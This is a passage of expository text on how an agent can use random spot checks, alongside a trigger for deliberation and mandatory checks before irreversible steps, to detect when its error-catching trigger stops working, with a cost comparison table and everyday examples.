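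Random checks are useful mainly because they measure how often the trigger misses. A random check would find an error about 1% of the time in familiar conditions and 36% of the time after the shift. Suppose the agent reviews its checks in batches of ten and switches to constant deliberation if a batch contains at least two errors. In familiar conditions, it would switch by mistake after about one batch in 200. After the shift, the first batch would reveal the problem 92% of the time and would take about 111 cases to complete.

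| Policy | Cost of 1,000 familiar cases | Cost of 1,000 cases after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 1,670 | 36,600 |
| Trigger with 10% random checks | 1,750 | 33,500 |
| Trigger with 10% random checks, switching when a batch contains two errors | about 1,770 | about 9,300 |
| Constant deliberation | 2,500 | 6,000 |

The switching policy therefore gains most of the benefit of constant deliberation after a shift and keeps most of the trigger's savings before it. However, it can't measure a good trigger's hit rate very precisely. In 1,000 familiar cases, the trigger misses about ten errors, and the random checks find about one of them. At that rate, the agent would need many thousands of cases to distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 85%, but far fewer to detect a collapse in the hit rate.

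Random selection makes these estimates possible. If the agent checks each silent case with a probability of 10%, every error it finds stands for about ten. Checks at fixed stages don't support such estimates, because errors may be more or less common at those stages than elsewhere. A regular schedule can also coincide with a pattern in the world and miss the same cases every time, as when an inspector who visits a factory every Monday never sees the Friday night shift.

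Fixed stages are better when a single error would do irreparable harm. A 10% random check would let through 90% of the errors the trigger misses, so a surgical team needs to confirm before every incision that it is operating on the correct leg. A designer can combine all three methods, with a trigger for ordinary steps, a mandatory check before irreversible ones, and random checks to test whether the trigger still works.

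Random checks reveal only the errors that deliberation can recognise. If the agent's deliberation relies on the same false assumption as its default response, the checks will find no errors and the trigger will appear to work perfectly. A driver who stops to think at one junction in ten, but considers only what happened there before, will keep confirming a priority rule that has since changed. Measuring these missed errors requires some checks to compare the agent's answer with an outside source, such as the road authority's current rules.
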